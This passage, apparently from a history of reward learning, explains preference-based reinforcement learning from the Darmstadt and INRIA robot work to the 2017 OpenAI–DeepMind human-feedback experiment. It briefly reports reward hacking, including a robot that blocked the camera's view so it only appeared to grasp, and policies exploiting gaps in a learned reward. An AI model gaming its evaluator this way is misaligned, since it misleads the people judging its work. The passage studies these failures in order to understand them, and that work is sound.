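k = θ₀² · exp( −‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁² )

where θ₀ sets how widely ratings vary and θ₁ how quickly similarity fades with distance. If only one run has a rating, R, the prediction for another run has

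mean = k·R / (θ₀² + ν²)

variance = θ₀² − k² / (θ₀² + ν²)

where ν is the typical size of the rating noise. Suppose θ₀ is 500, ν is 100, and a person has rated one grasp 800. For a very similar grasp, with k at 90% of its maximum, the predicted rating is 692, give or take 235. For a very different one, with k at 10%, it is 77, give or take 498.

The robot uses this uncertainty to decide when to request a rating. After each round of attempts, it picks the run most likely to beat the best one so far. It requests a rating only if that run is unrated and the uncertainty is more than λ times the noise. With λ at 3, as in the robot experiment, the similar grasp in the example would fail this test and the different one would pass. If a run passes, the robot repeats it for the person to judge.

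The experiment used a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot had to pick up a cardboard box, weighted with metal bars, without a camera or any information about the object. It controlled 15 finger joints and represented each grasp by its fingertip forces. A person rated the grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000.

The robot made 150 grasps in each of three trials. In all three, it learned to lift the box securely and keep it the right way round, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings respectively. The third trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint failed partway through. The robot had to find a different grasp, and its new attempts were so unlike the rated ones that the system started requesting ratings again.

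A hand-written reward for total fingertip force also taught the robot to lift the box, but not to keep its orientation. The group called this reward naive, so it was a weak baseline. The learned reward also worked without new ratings in the one trial the group ran with a wooden pestle.

The method depended on describing each run by a few features. When the group instead tried to predict ratings directly from the 100 control parameters of a simulated arm, it found no good solution within 50 ratings. INRIA's attempt to learn a utility function from network weights had failed in a similar way.

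### Asking only when the answer matters

A rating can make the reward model more accurate without changing what the robot does. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) therefore introduced a rule that estimates how much a rating would change the policy. The program updates the policy once with the current reward model and once as if the person had given a plausible rating. If the two policies are nearly the same, it does not ask for the rating.

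The new rule needed fewer than half as many ratings as the old one to learn to swing a simulated pendulum upright. Unlike the new rule, the old one kept requesting ratings on the simulated arm after the policy had stopped improving. A real robot then learned the pendulum task in all three trials with about eight ratings on average.

One feature in the pendulum task was the total energy of the swing, which helps to distinguish a good preparatory swing from a direct attempt that cannot succeed. A designer would struggle to say what the energy should be, but the program could learn it from the ratings.

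People gave the feedback in all the real-robot experiments, which was still unusual in this field. However, Daniel and colleagues were the raters themselves and left tests with non-experts to future work.

### From whole runs to single steps

Daniel's reward model gives each run a single number. That is enough for an algorithm that searches for good control parameters, but the Bellman equation needs a reward at every step. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, learned one from comparisons of whole trajectories. Their method repeats four steps:

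1. Fit a utility function to all the comparisons so far.
2. Improve the policy, using the utility function as the reward.
3. Run the new policy ten times.
4. Request one comparison, between a new trajectory and the best one so far.

The utility of a trajectory is the sum of the utilities of its states, and later states may count for less:

U(τ) = u(s₀) + γ·u(s₁) + γ²·u(s₂) + …

u(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

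where the φ's are features of a state and the w's are weights to be learned. Take two 60-step runs of a pendulum, without discounting. In the first it spends 20 steps upright and 40 hanging down, and in the second 5 upright and 55 hanging. If the expert prefers the first, then

15 · (u(upright) − u(hanging)) > 0

so an upright step must be worth more than a hanging one. A judgment about whole runs has become information about single steps.

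This solves the credit assignment problem by assuming that the utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. The assumption can accommodate an expert who dislikes even a brief collision, since the collision states can have very low utilities. It fails for an expert who cares only about the highest point the pendulum reaches, because the utility of a step then depends on the rest of the run. INRIA had made the same assumption in 2013, when it first used a state's weight as a reward.

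In the grid world, each square had its own weight. For tasks with continuous states, the program used *kernel features*, each of which measures how close the current state is to one of several hundred states the program has already visited. A feature is 1 at that visited state and falls towards 0 with distance. If a pendulum feature has a width of 20°, its value is 0.88 at 10° away and 0.14 at 40° away. A comparison therefore also affects the estimated utility of nearby states, and the utility function can fit curves that a weighted sum of the raw angle and speed could not.

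### Sampling plausible utility functions

Like INRIA's later system, the method of Wirth and colleagues gave each list of weights a probability. They started with a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, and multiplied by the following factor for each of the n answers:

(n − 1)/n · [d > 0] + 1/n · 1/(1 + e^(−m·d))

Here d is the utility of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, [d > 0] is 1 if the weights fit the answer and 0 otherwise, and m is a constant. With ten answers, the factor is at least 0.95 for an answer that the weights fit and at most 0.05 for one they don't. Fitting one more answer therefore always matters more than widening the utility gaps for the others. As in INRIA's error model, an answer that doesn't fit makes a utility function less likely but doesn't rule it out.

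No formula gives the resulting distribution, so the program draws 200,000 sample lists of weights and discards the first half. It then uses either the average of the remaining lists or the most probable one. The team also tested a simpler version, adapted from an early inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, that finds a single list of weights by linear programming. The simpler version took less than a tenth of a second, while sampling took between 80 and 150 seconds.

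### Learning from old runs

The program now needs to know how good each action is in the long run. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = u(s) + γ · E Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues had looked for a version of the Bellman equation that worked with preferences alone. The 2016 method instead turns the preferences into numbers, so the usual equation applies.

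The program records the state, action and next state for every move it makes, and estimates Q from this record. The record doesn't depend on the expert's preferences, so it remains useful when a new comparison changes the utility function. The program then recalculates the utility of each recorded state, draws a new action a′ from the current policy and solves for Q again. In the pendulum experiment, 40 rounds of ten 60-step runs produced 24,000 recorded moves while using only 41 comparisons.

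Earlier methods needed dozens of trial runs for each question, a model of the task, a large set of moves recorded in advance, or a simulator that could restart from any state. The 2016 method only has to run its current policy from the usual starting point, so it can also be used on a machine that nobody can simulate accurately. In his thesis, Wirth described it as the only model-free preference-based method that could reuse its samples.

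### Limiting each update

Early in training, the utility function is a rough guess. A policy that immediately chose the best action according to that guess would produce ten nearly identical runs, and comparing them would reveal little. The team therefore adapted *relative entropy policy search* (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altun had introduced in 2010 for ordinary rewards. It looks for the policy with the highest average Q, subject to

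KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≤ ε

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For every option, it multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and adds up the results. It is 0 if nothing has changed. The solution is

new probability ∝ old probability · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η )

where V(s) is a baseline for the state, and the algorithm sets η so that the policy stays within the limit. In tasks with continuous actions, the program applies these weights to the actions it has recorded and fits a new policy to them.

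Suppose a policy chooses left or right with equal probability, right is better, and ε is 0.1. The first update raises the probability of right to 72%, the second to about 90% and the third to over 99%. With ε at 0.5, the first update would raise it to 95%.

### A moving limit and a fixed anchor

Developers of language models also use the KL divergence, but usually to measure the distance from the model they started with. During training, they maximise

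average reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-action example, if right is worth 1 more than left and β is 1, the best policy chooses right 73% of the time. More training doesn't change this, because the starting point stays fixed. REPS measures each update from the latest policy, so a series of small updates can end up anywhere.

The two methods also respond differently to the scale of the reward. If every utility is multiplied by ten, REPS produces the same policy, because η grows with the utilities. Under the fixed penalty, the probability of choosing right rises from 73% to more than 99.99%. This matters for rewards learned from comparisons, because this scaling doesn't change the expert's ranking.

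The reasons for using them partly overlap. Daniel and colleagues chose REPS because their reward model was reliable only near runs the robot had already tried, and developers of language models similarly worry about high scores for unfamiliar text. But the Darmstadt robots started with poor policies and could request new feedback as they moved away from those policies. A language model starts with abilities worth keeping, and its reward model often stays the same throughout this training.

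Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm for deep networks, is more similar to REPS in that it also limits how much each update changes the policy. OpenAI and DeepMind used TRPO in 2017. Wirth described it as incorporating the ideas of REPS but traced the principle to work by Sham Kakade in 2001, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the later method came from Darmstadt.

Wirth's thesis revised the program to start each update from whichever earlier policy currently has the highest estimated value, which is another difference from a fixed anchor. When a comparison changes the utility function, an older policy may turn out to be better than the latest one. In the grid world, with ε at 0.3, the program went back more than three rounds on average.

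### Choosing the next comparison

In the 2016 version, the program picks the new trajectory with the highest estimated utility and asks whether it is better than the best one so far. It relies on the policy's randomness to produce varied trajectories and does not search for the most informative question. Wirth and colleagues concluded that elaborate methods for directing exploration might be unnecessary.

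The thesis qualified this conclusion. Wirth tested four rules for choosing among recorded trajectories:

- *Expected improvement*, the 2016 rule, picks the trajectory with the highest estimated utility.
- *Query by disagreement* picks the one whose comparison with the current best divides the sampled utility functions most evenly.
- *Expected utility of selection* is INRIA's criterion from 2012.
- *Expected belief change* applies Wilson and colleagues' rule of that name to utility functions instead of policies.

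On the bicycle task, all four criteria worked about equally well, and five comparisons were usually enough. In the grid world, the last two did better than the others. On the pendulum, expected improvement and INRIA's criterion both had trouble improving on a mediocre policy. Wirth recommended expected belief change, the only criterion that did well on every task. These experiments did not fully test INRIA's approach, which searches for a new policy to demonstrate instead of choosing from existing runs.

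### Four simulated tasks

A program made all the comparisons in the 2016 experiments, using a hidden reward and making no mistakes. No person gave feedback.

| Task | Trials | Comparisons | Outside baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 20 | About 25 | INRIA's 2014 method | Better than the baseline |
| Bicycle | 20 | 26 | None | Linear programming and average weights did best |
| Pendulum swing-up | 20 | 41 | None | Most probable weights converged fastest |
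| Acrobot | 10 | 16 | EPMC | Median return of −211, against −385 |

Linear programming did well on all four tasks, so the computationally demanding sampling brought little benefit when the answers were free of errors. The main advantage of sampling is that it estimates how uncertain the utility function is, but the 2016 version did not use this information. The thesis added a bonus for states with uncertain utilities, which helped some runs in the grid world avoid poor solutions but made little difference on the pendulum.

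The new method's clearest improvement over an earlier method was on the acrobot task. The return falls by 1 for every step before the robot swings up to its target, so the new method needed about 170 fewer steps than EPMC, Wirth's method from 2013. But random policies rarely reach the target, and the team made sure that every trial produced a usable comparison within the first three rounds. Wirth later wrote that part of the advantage over EPMC probably came from the more flexible policy, not the new way of learning from comparisons.

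The team also tuned several settings by hand on these tasks, including ε. As with EPMC, the totals leave out the comparisons used for tuning.

In the thesis, Wirth tested how mistaken answers affected learning. When random noise changed some of the answers on the pendulum task, the program still learned but needed substantially more comparisons. On the bicycle task, with an error model from INRIA, the typical training run did better than INRIA's method, but the worst quarter had trouble converging. Wirth attributed this trouble to the way the program explores. It relies on random variation in the policy, so its attempts at the task are usually similar and therefore hard to compare correctly, whereas INRIA's directed search for a new demonstration produces more varied ones.

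Computing time was another obstacle, because one round could take up to half an hour. Wirth did not use deep networks because they needed a lot of data and computation, but suggested they might represent more complex utility functions. Wirth defended the thesis on 21 June 2017. The published version already discusses the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment, which used a deep network for this purpose, and notes that it scaled much better but needed a large number of comparisons.

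## The Darmstadt surveys of 2013 and 2017

Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz of Darmstadt presented a 13-page preliminary survey of preference-based reinforcement learning at the Prague workshop in 2013. With Riad Akrour and Gerhard Neumann, they published a 46-page successor in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2017. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2017 survey as "a direct precursor to our work". The two Darmstadt surveys show what researchers in the field thought they had achieved and how their view changed in four years.

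### The field in 2013

Wirth and Fürnkranz began by noting that the field had no common definition of a preference and no agreement on what a learner could assume about its task. They covered five algorithms and sorted them by how each derives preferences between policies from preferences between trajectories. *Value-based* methods assign a number to each policy or action, while *relational* methods compare policies directly.

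A relational method needs a rule for deciding when one policy is better than another. The strictest rule listed requires every trajectory of the better policy to be preferred to every trajectory of the other. If both policies give every action a nonzero probability, neither can be better under this rule. Stochastic dominance, the 2012 rule, is less demanding. Under a third rule, the better policy is the one more likely to produce the preferred trajectory, but comparisons between policies can then form cycles.

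The value-based group oddly combined INRIA's utility functions with preference-based policy iteration, which only records which of two actions is better. Wirth and Fürnkranz justified the grouping by writing each preference as a number, 1 if the first action is better and 0 if not.

Wirth and Fürnkranz's most useful idea was to divide the work into a cycle. The learner produces trajectories, the expert compares them, and the learner infers a reward function from the comparisons and looks for a policy that earns a high reward. Every paper they knew of tried to solve all these steps at once. They argued that this was unnecessary, because ordinary reinforcement learning could already find a policy for a given reward and only learning from the comparisons was new. INRIA's system at the same workshop already used standard reinforcement learning in this way, as did the Darmstadt method of 2016.

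### What the expert compares

The 2017 survey classifies methods by their design choices, starting with the type of feedback. Its main table has 15 entries, some of which cover two papers. Eleven use comparisons between trajectories, three use comparisons between states, and one uses comparisons between actions.

Wirth and colleagues explain these choices as a division of labour between the expert and the algorithm. Comparisons between actions are the easiest for the algorithm, which can take the preferred action in each state, but they require the expert to foresee the consequences. A chess player who looks only one move ahead will prefer capturing a knight to a quiet move that wins the game later. Such short-sighted answers are hard to combine, because knowing the best immediate move in each of two positions doesn't show which position is worth reaching.

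Comparisons between states connect different parts of the task, but the expert still has to estimate what will happen next. If the expert judges only the states themselves, the learner can't tell whether one visit to the best state is worth more than a long stay in a fairly good one.

Comparing trajectories requires the least from the expert but leaves credit assignment to the algorithm. Most researchers accepted this trade-off because they wanted to spare the expert the difficult part.

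### What the learner stores

The second choice is what to learn from the comparisons, and here the 2017 survey replaced the old division with three groups:

- *Learning a policy* directly has two entries, policy racing and Oregon State's distribution over policies. These were the relational methods of 2013.
- *Learning a preference model*, which predicts the better of two actions in a state, also has two. One is preference-based policy iteration, which therefore left the value-based group, and the other covers Wirth and Fürnkranz's two methods from 2013.
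- *Learning a utility function* has the other eleven.

The third group is so large that the survey divides it again, by what receives a number.

| Kind of utility | What it scores | How it handles credit assignment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A state, including what should follow | Leaves it to the expert | Chess annotations |
| Return | A whole trajectory | Avoids it | INRIA, 2012 |
| Reward | A single step | Assumes that the steps add up | Darmstadt, 2016 |

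In the treasure hunt, with a reward of 1 at the treasure and a discount factor of 0.95, the square next to the treasure has a value of 0.95 but a reward of 0. A return-based utility assigns no number to that square. If someone builds a wall between the square and the treasure, the old value is wrong because the robot has to go round, but the reward is still correct. Wirth and colleagues therefore consider reward-based utilities easier to transfer to new situations, and often simpler to learn.

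Learning a reward for single steps requires assuming that the expert's judgment depends only on what the program records about each step. Suppose a person watches a robot carry a cup and can see whether it is full, but the robot can't detect this. The person may then give opposite verdicts on two runs with identical records, and no reward for single steps can explain both.

The last two kinds are hard to tell apart. The survey cites INRIA's 2011 method under both, while Wirth's thesis lists it only as return-based. Wirth and colleagues avoided calling any of these functions a reward, because the estimate changes with each new comparison and the expert's true criterion may be impossible to recover.

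### Measuring disagreement with the expert

To fit a utility function, the learner needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the function fits the expert's answers. Let d be the utility of the preferred trajectory minus the utility of the other one. If d is negative, the function ranks the two trajectories in the opposite order from the expert. The ranking SVM uses the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − d), which is zero when d is at least 1.

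The alternative is to predict how likely the expert's answer was:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp U(τ₁) / (exp U(τ₁) + exp U(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The *logistic loss* is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment, attributes the formula to a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It also compares the formula to Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

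| Utility gap d | Predicted probability of the expert's answer | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 0.05 |

Both losses flatten out, or *saturate*, when the function clearly agrees with the expert, but a purely linear loss, −d, does not. With a linear loss, widening one gap from 3 to 6 lowers the total by 3, while pushing another from 0.5 down to −2 raises it by only 2.5. The learner could therefore get one answer wrong just to widen the gap on another that was already right. With the logistic loss, the same two changes lower the total by 0.05 and raise it by 1.65.

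The logistic loss has a further advantage when experts make mistakes. Suppose an expert judges the same pair many times and prefers the first trajectory in 60% of cases. The logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 60%. If the expert prefers the first trajectory in 95% of cases, the best gap is 2.94. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1 in both cases, so the gap doesn't show whether the preference was weak or strong.

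Chess annotations are evidence that people err as the logistic formula assumes. In the thesis, Wirth compared annotators' judgments of positions with the hand-tuned evaluation in the Cuckoo chess program. When annotators had given two positions neighbouring marks, such as a slight and a moderate advantage, the evaluation matched their ordering in 61% to 69% of cases, compared with 83% when the marks were at opposite ends of the scale.

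Wirth then trained the program with each loss. The logistic version played substantially better than the hinge version, but still worse than the original. To find out why, Wirth removed every preference that contradicted the original evaluation. Training with either loss then recovered the original's quality from as little as 10% of the remaining data, and Wirth concluded that the obstacle was noise rather than missing information. However, Wirth cleaned the data using the same evaluation that training was meant to recover, so the test can't show whether the annotator or Cuckoo was wrong in each deleted case.

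Saturation also does little to limit the effect of gross mistakes. If the true utility function implies a gap of −10 for a wrong answer, the hinge loss is 11 and the logistic loss is 10, so one such answer can still shift the estimate a lot. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, so its loss can't exceed 3.

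### What remained unsolved

Wirth and colleagues considered the difficulty of the learning problem the most serious obstacle. A learner needed either many comparisons or a few well-chosen features, and choosing the features took expert knowledge. On standard test problems such as the pendulum, good methods needed 5 to 40 comparisons. The best chess results came from tuning about 15 weights with 2.12 million comparisons.

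In their survey, Wirth and colleagues found few practical applications. In one, by Kupcsik and colleagues, a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. Its performance improved steadily over about 80 updates, but it is unclear from the paper how many comparisons this took. In another, Jain and colleagues taught simulated robots 35 tasks, such as moving a knife past a person, using features designed in advance. Most other papers used toy problems and often changed the noise or stopping rules, so Wirth and colleagues considered a satisfactory comparison of the algorithms impossible.

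The discussion of open questions returns to two problems that had motivated the field. One was incomparable outcomes, since no utility-based method could offer a choice of policies when the expert declined to rank two goals. The survey suggests combining a utility that has one number for each goal with existing multi-objective algorithms.

The 2013 survey still had separate symbols for incomparable and equally good outcomes. The 2017 survey has no symbol for incomparability. It defines two options as equal if neither is strictly better, which covers both cases. It also drops the three dominance rules and states the goal as a policy that makes preferred trajectories more probable than rejected ones. As utility functions took over, the partial order, once the starting point of a theory, was now listed as an open problem.

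The other old problem was avoiding disasters. Wirth and colleagues write that preference-based methods could not yet limit how badly a policy might do in the worst case, such as a robot damaging itself. Every method in the survey weighted all comparisons equally, and they suggest giving more weight to those that involve dangerous trajectories. But someone would have to choose the weights, which could bring back the arbitrary choice behind the −60 for a patient's death.

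A learner also has to explore two unknowns at once, what its actions do and what the expert wants. Most methods relied on random changes to the policy to reveal both, while INRIA searched for each separately. Nobody had a principled way of combining the two searches.

The survey also proposes combining different kinds of feedback. A learner could first estimate the utility function from demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning, and then refine the estimate with comparisons. Kupcsik and colleagues had found that mixing comparisons with numerical ratings worked better in the handover task, but the survey calls for more experiments with people.

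One gap was in the theory behind the utility-based approach. A loss measures how well a utility function fits the expert's answers, but the aim is a good policy, and Wirth and colleagues admit that the relationship between fit and policy quality is unclear. The first chess study had already shown that the two can differ widely.

### One more utility-based method

Wirth and colleagues submitted the survey in December 2016, half a year before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper appeared, and revised it in November 2017. The revision lists that paper's method among the eleven utility-based entries. The method learns from trajectories, uses a reward-based utility, and collects new comparisons while the policy is still improving, and each of these choices has a precedent in the table.

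The table's last column lists what each method requires, such as a model of the task or a policy with a fixed set of parameters. It is empty only for the Darmstadt method of 2016 and the method of Christiano and colleagues, which makes them the most widely applicable by the survey's criteria. They differed mainly in their utility functions. Darmstadt used kernel features, which required too much computation for tasks with many dimensions, and Christiano and colleagues overcame this problem with a deep network.

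Wirth and colleagues concluded that the new method "greatly improves on the scalability of the learning process" but needs a large number of preferences. They found it interesting that the method had beaten learning from numerical rewards on several tasks, and added that it took several hundred comparisons to do so. They thought future work could either make kernel methods work on larger problems or make deep networks learn from less data.

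Counting comparisons was a natural way to judge efficiency when each one could mean watching a complete run, but it is less suitable for clips that last a second or two. Christiano and colleagues estimated they had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as INRIA while using less than ten times as much human time.

The survey's table of losses lists only Christiano and colleagues as users of the plain logistic formula, and the thesis adds Wirth's own later experiments to the same row. The Darmstadt method of 2016 had used the formula as one part of a more complicated expression. Christiano and colleagues took the formula from the statistical literature, so their later use of it is not evidence that they drew on the Darmstadt work.

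In the revised survey, Wirth and colleagues write that they know of no algorithm that can handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. This is hard to reconcile with the new paper, in which Christiano and colleagues say that their clips generally start in different states and that their method can handle this.

A trajectory may win because it had a better start. For example, two 20-step clips might show a pendulum that earns 1 for each upright step and 0 for each hanging step. In the first clip, the pendulum starts upright and falls after 15 steps. In the second, it starts hanging down and swings up for the last 5. The first clip scores 15 and the second 5, but a person may well prefer the second as the better performance. A reward model trained to give the preferred clip the higher total will then rate hanging above being upright.

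In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz dealt with different starting states by adding an imaginary first state that leads to the real ones at random. All trajectories then formally start in the same place, but the learner still can't tell a lucky start from skill. The 2017 survey proposes a better remedy, comparing each trajectory with what the policy would be expected to achieve from the same start. If the policy is expected to score 18 from the upright start and 2 from the hanging one, the first clip falls 3 short and the second does 3 better than expected, which matches the person's answer.

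Christiano and colleagues made no such correction. Their formula adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, so it relies on people judging what they see in the clip rather than how well the program handled its starting position. The survey's statement is therefore too strong if it means no method could learn from such comparisons, but it is true if it means no method could correct for an unequal start.

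## The OpenAI and DeepMind experiment of 2017

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI worked with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They became interested in comparisons because of concerns about AI safety, including reward hacking. Wirth and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on reward hacking that Amodei and Christiano helped write.

The team wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. But a deep network may need to play a game for thousands of hours before it plays well, and no one can score all of that. A learned function therefore had to do most of the scoring, as it had at INRIA and Darmstadt.

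### Three processes at once

The method of Christiano and colleagues uses separate neural networks for the policy and the reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it, using the reward model's output as the reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent runs and shows them to a person.
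3. A training process fits the reward model to the person's answers.

The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training while the person watches clips, and the reward can change at any moment. The team therefore chose algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, using TRPO for simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games.

The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. If the person chooses "can't tell", the program discards the pair and does not use it to train the reward model. The last two options distinguish equal outcomes from incomparable ones, a distinction the Darmstadt survey had dropped.

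To predict an answer, the program adds up the reward model's output over each clip and applies the logistic formula. Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. Then

P(first preferred) = e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73

The team's allowance for random answers, a 10% chance, lowers this slightly:

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

The logistic loss is 0.35 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.23 if the person chooses the second. A tie gives the average, 0.79. This would fall to 0.69 if the two sums were equal, so training on ties pulls the sums together.

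Akrour and colleagues at INRIA had allowed for human mistakes since 2013, but they assumed that these disappear once the gap in quality between the behaviours being compared is large enough. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people keep making some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Both assumptions are guesses, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, warns that the learner may infer the wrong preferences from people whose errors follow some other pattern.

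To choose its questions, the program trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and keeps those on which the models' predictions differ most. It is likely to ask about a pair if the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the first clip wins, but not if all three predict 50%, because their predictions are the same. The program puts the three models' rewards on a common scale and trains the policy on their average.

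Comparisons are most frequent at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons show a policy with random weights, and the rate then halves over the first two million steps.

### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the team hid from the learner and kept for measuring results. They also had to remove less obvious hints. A robot simulator usually ends the run when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters, so the team replaced such endings with a penalty that the learner had to discover from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

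| Task | Comparisons | Who answered | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors (an author for two tasks) | Roughly 35 to 60 minutes each |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | About 5 hours each |
| Backflip | 900 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars | 1,300 | Authors | Not reported |

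The contractors took three to five seconds per answer. They knew nothing about the algorithm, so the experiment is a better test of how the method works with ordinary users than the experiments with INRIA's e-puck or Darmstadt's robot arm, where the researchers gave the feedback themselves. But each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the results with simulated experts are averages of three or five runs.

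On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the method close to reinforcement learning with the true reward, though training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. With 1,400 simulated answers, the method did slightly better than training with the true reward. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave better guidance because it also credited behaviour that usually comes just before success. In the conference version, they added that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration might explain the difference. These possible explanations make the result weaker evidence that learning from comparisons can work better than learning from rewards.

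The contractors also received instructions on how to judge the clips. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. This is close to a reward function in words. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers led to much better results than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions put standing upright first. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful, so whoever wrote the instructions deserves part of the credit for the result.

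The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Training with human answers often worked only about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated ones. The team suspected that human answers were less effective because of mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which concentrated the questions in a few stages of training.

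With human answers, the program never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put it more bluntly than the paper in *Learning through human feedback*, writing that the method "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. The method did best on Enduro, a racing game in which a program acting at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns a reward. The contractors preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, and with their answers the method beat the standard algorithm that had the true reward.

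### A backflip in under an hour

The team then taught behaviours for which the simulators had no reward. They trained Hopper to do repeated backflips, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, and the Enduro car to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The car managed this much of the time, but changes in the scenery disrupted its driving.

According to the preprint, it is unclear how anyone could write a reward for these behaviours. Yet OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a short reward function for the backflip that took two hours to write and worked. OpenAI considered the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons. The backflip is therefore evidence that using comparisons can be quicker than writing a reward by hand and can give better results, but it doesn't show that comparisons can teach a behaviour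 that a hand-written reward can't.

Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning the backflip. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs make 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of that experience. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips are 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. Christiano and colleagues gave the share as less than 1% in the preprint's abstract but lowered it to about 0.1% in the published abstract, which doesn't fit either of these cases.

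The preprint also estimates that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day of computing and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would bring little benefit. Researchers at INRIA had spent three years working to reduce that number for robots whose owners would have to watch every demonstration.

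OpenAI reports one failure that the paper leaves out. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. An expert can rank bad behaviour lower only after noticing it. The team fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

### What happened without each part

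To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them one at a time, using simulated answers.

The most striking failure occurred when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only from clips of an unskilled policy and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on almost forever. Leike and colleagues explain that a changing policy reaches situations nobody has judged, where the reward model may predict too high a reward. The policy then learns to seek out those situations. Darmstadt's fixed archive of chess annotations had left a similar gap. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep comparing clips while the policy learns.

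Choosing questions by disagreement was less important, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The team called their rule a crude approximation and, citing INRIA's 2012 paper, wrote that a program should ideally ask the question whose answer has the highest expected value.

Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The simulated expert gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. At Darmstadt, Daniel and colleagues had preferred ratings because they carry more information than comparisons, and an exact score carries more than any human rating could. But comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The team thought this was because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the program used only the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. The scores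 contained no human error, so the test did not measure how reliably people rate clips. The team used comparisons mainly because they had found people much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

The team also tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, but would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. Shortening clips below one or two seconds saved little time, because people still needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. The team therefore used clips of about that length.

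### Clips as an answer to INRIA's problem with fragments

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues proposed an algorithm to find the fragment of a long run that decided the expert's verdict. It was still a proposal in their *Programming by Feedback*, which imagines a robot that asks whether the person dislikes its dancing or its running.

Clips make such an algorithm much less necessary. If a person rejects a 2,000-step run because of a collision, the learner has to consider all 2,000 steps as possible causes, but if the person rejects a 25-step clip that shows the collision, it has to consider only 25. The reward model still has to estimate how much each of those steps contributed. Like Darmstadt's 2016 method, it does this by assuming that a clip's utility is the sum of the rewards at each step.

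A clip also leaves out what happened before and after it. The contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before they started, because the clips alone often didn't show what the game was about. Their instructions told them to choose the clip in which better things happen, and to consider only what they could see. In the terms of the Darmstadt survey, they were judging reward rather than value. A person who gives credit for a promising position is predicting future reward, which the reinforcement learning algorithm already does. The learner could then count the same success twice, or stay in promising positions without finishing the task.

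The same instructions deal with clips that start in different states. Wilson and colleagues had avoided the problem by starting both clips in the same state, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. They also chose the starting states at random. Christiano and colleagues note that this wouldn't work for their robots, which could never reach most random combinations of joint positions and speeds.

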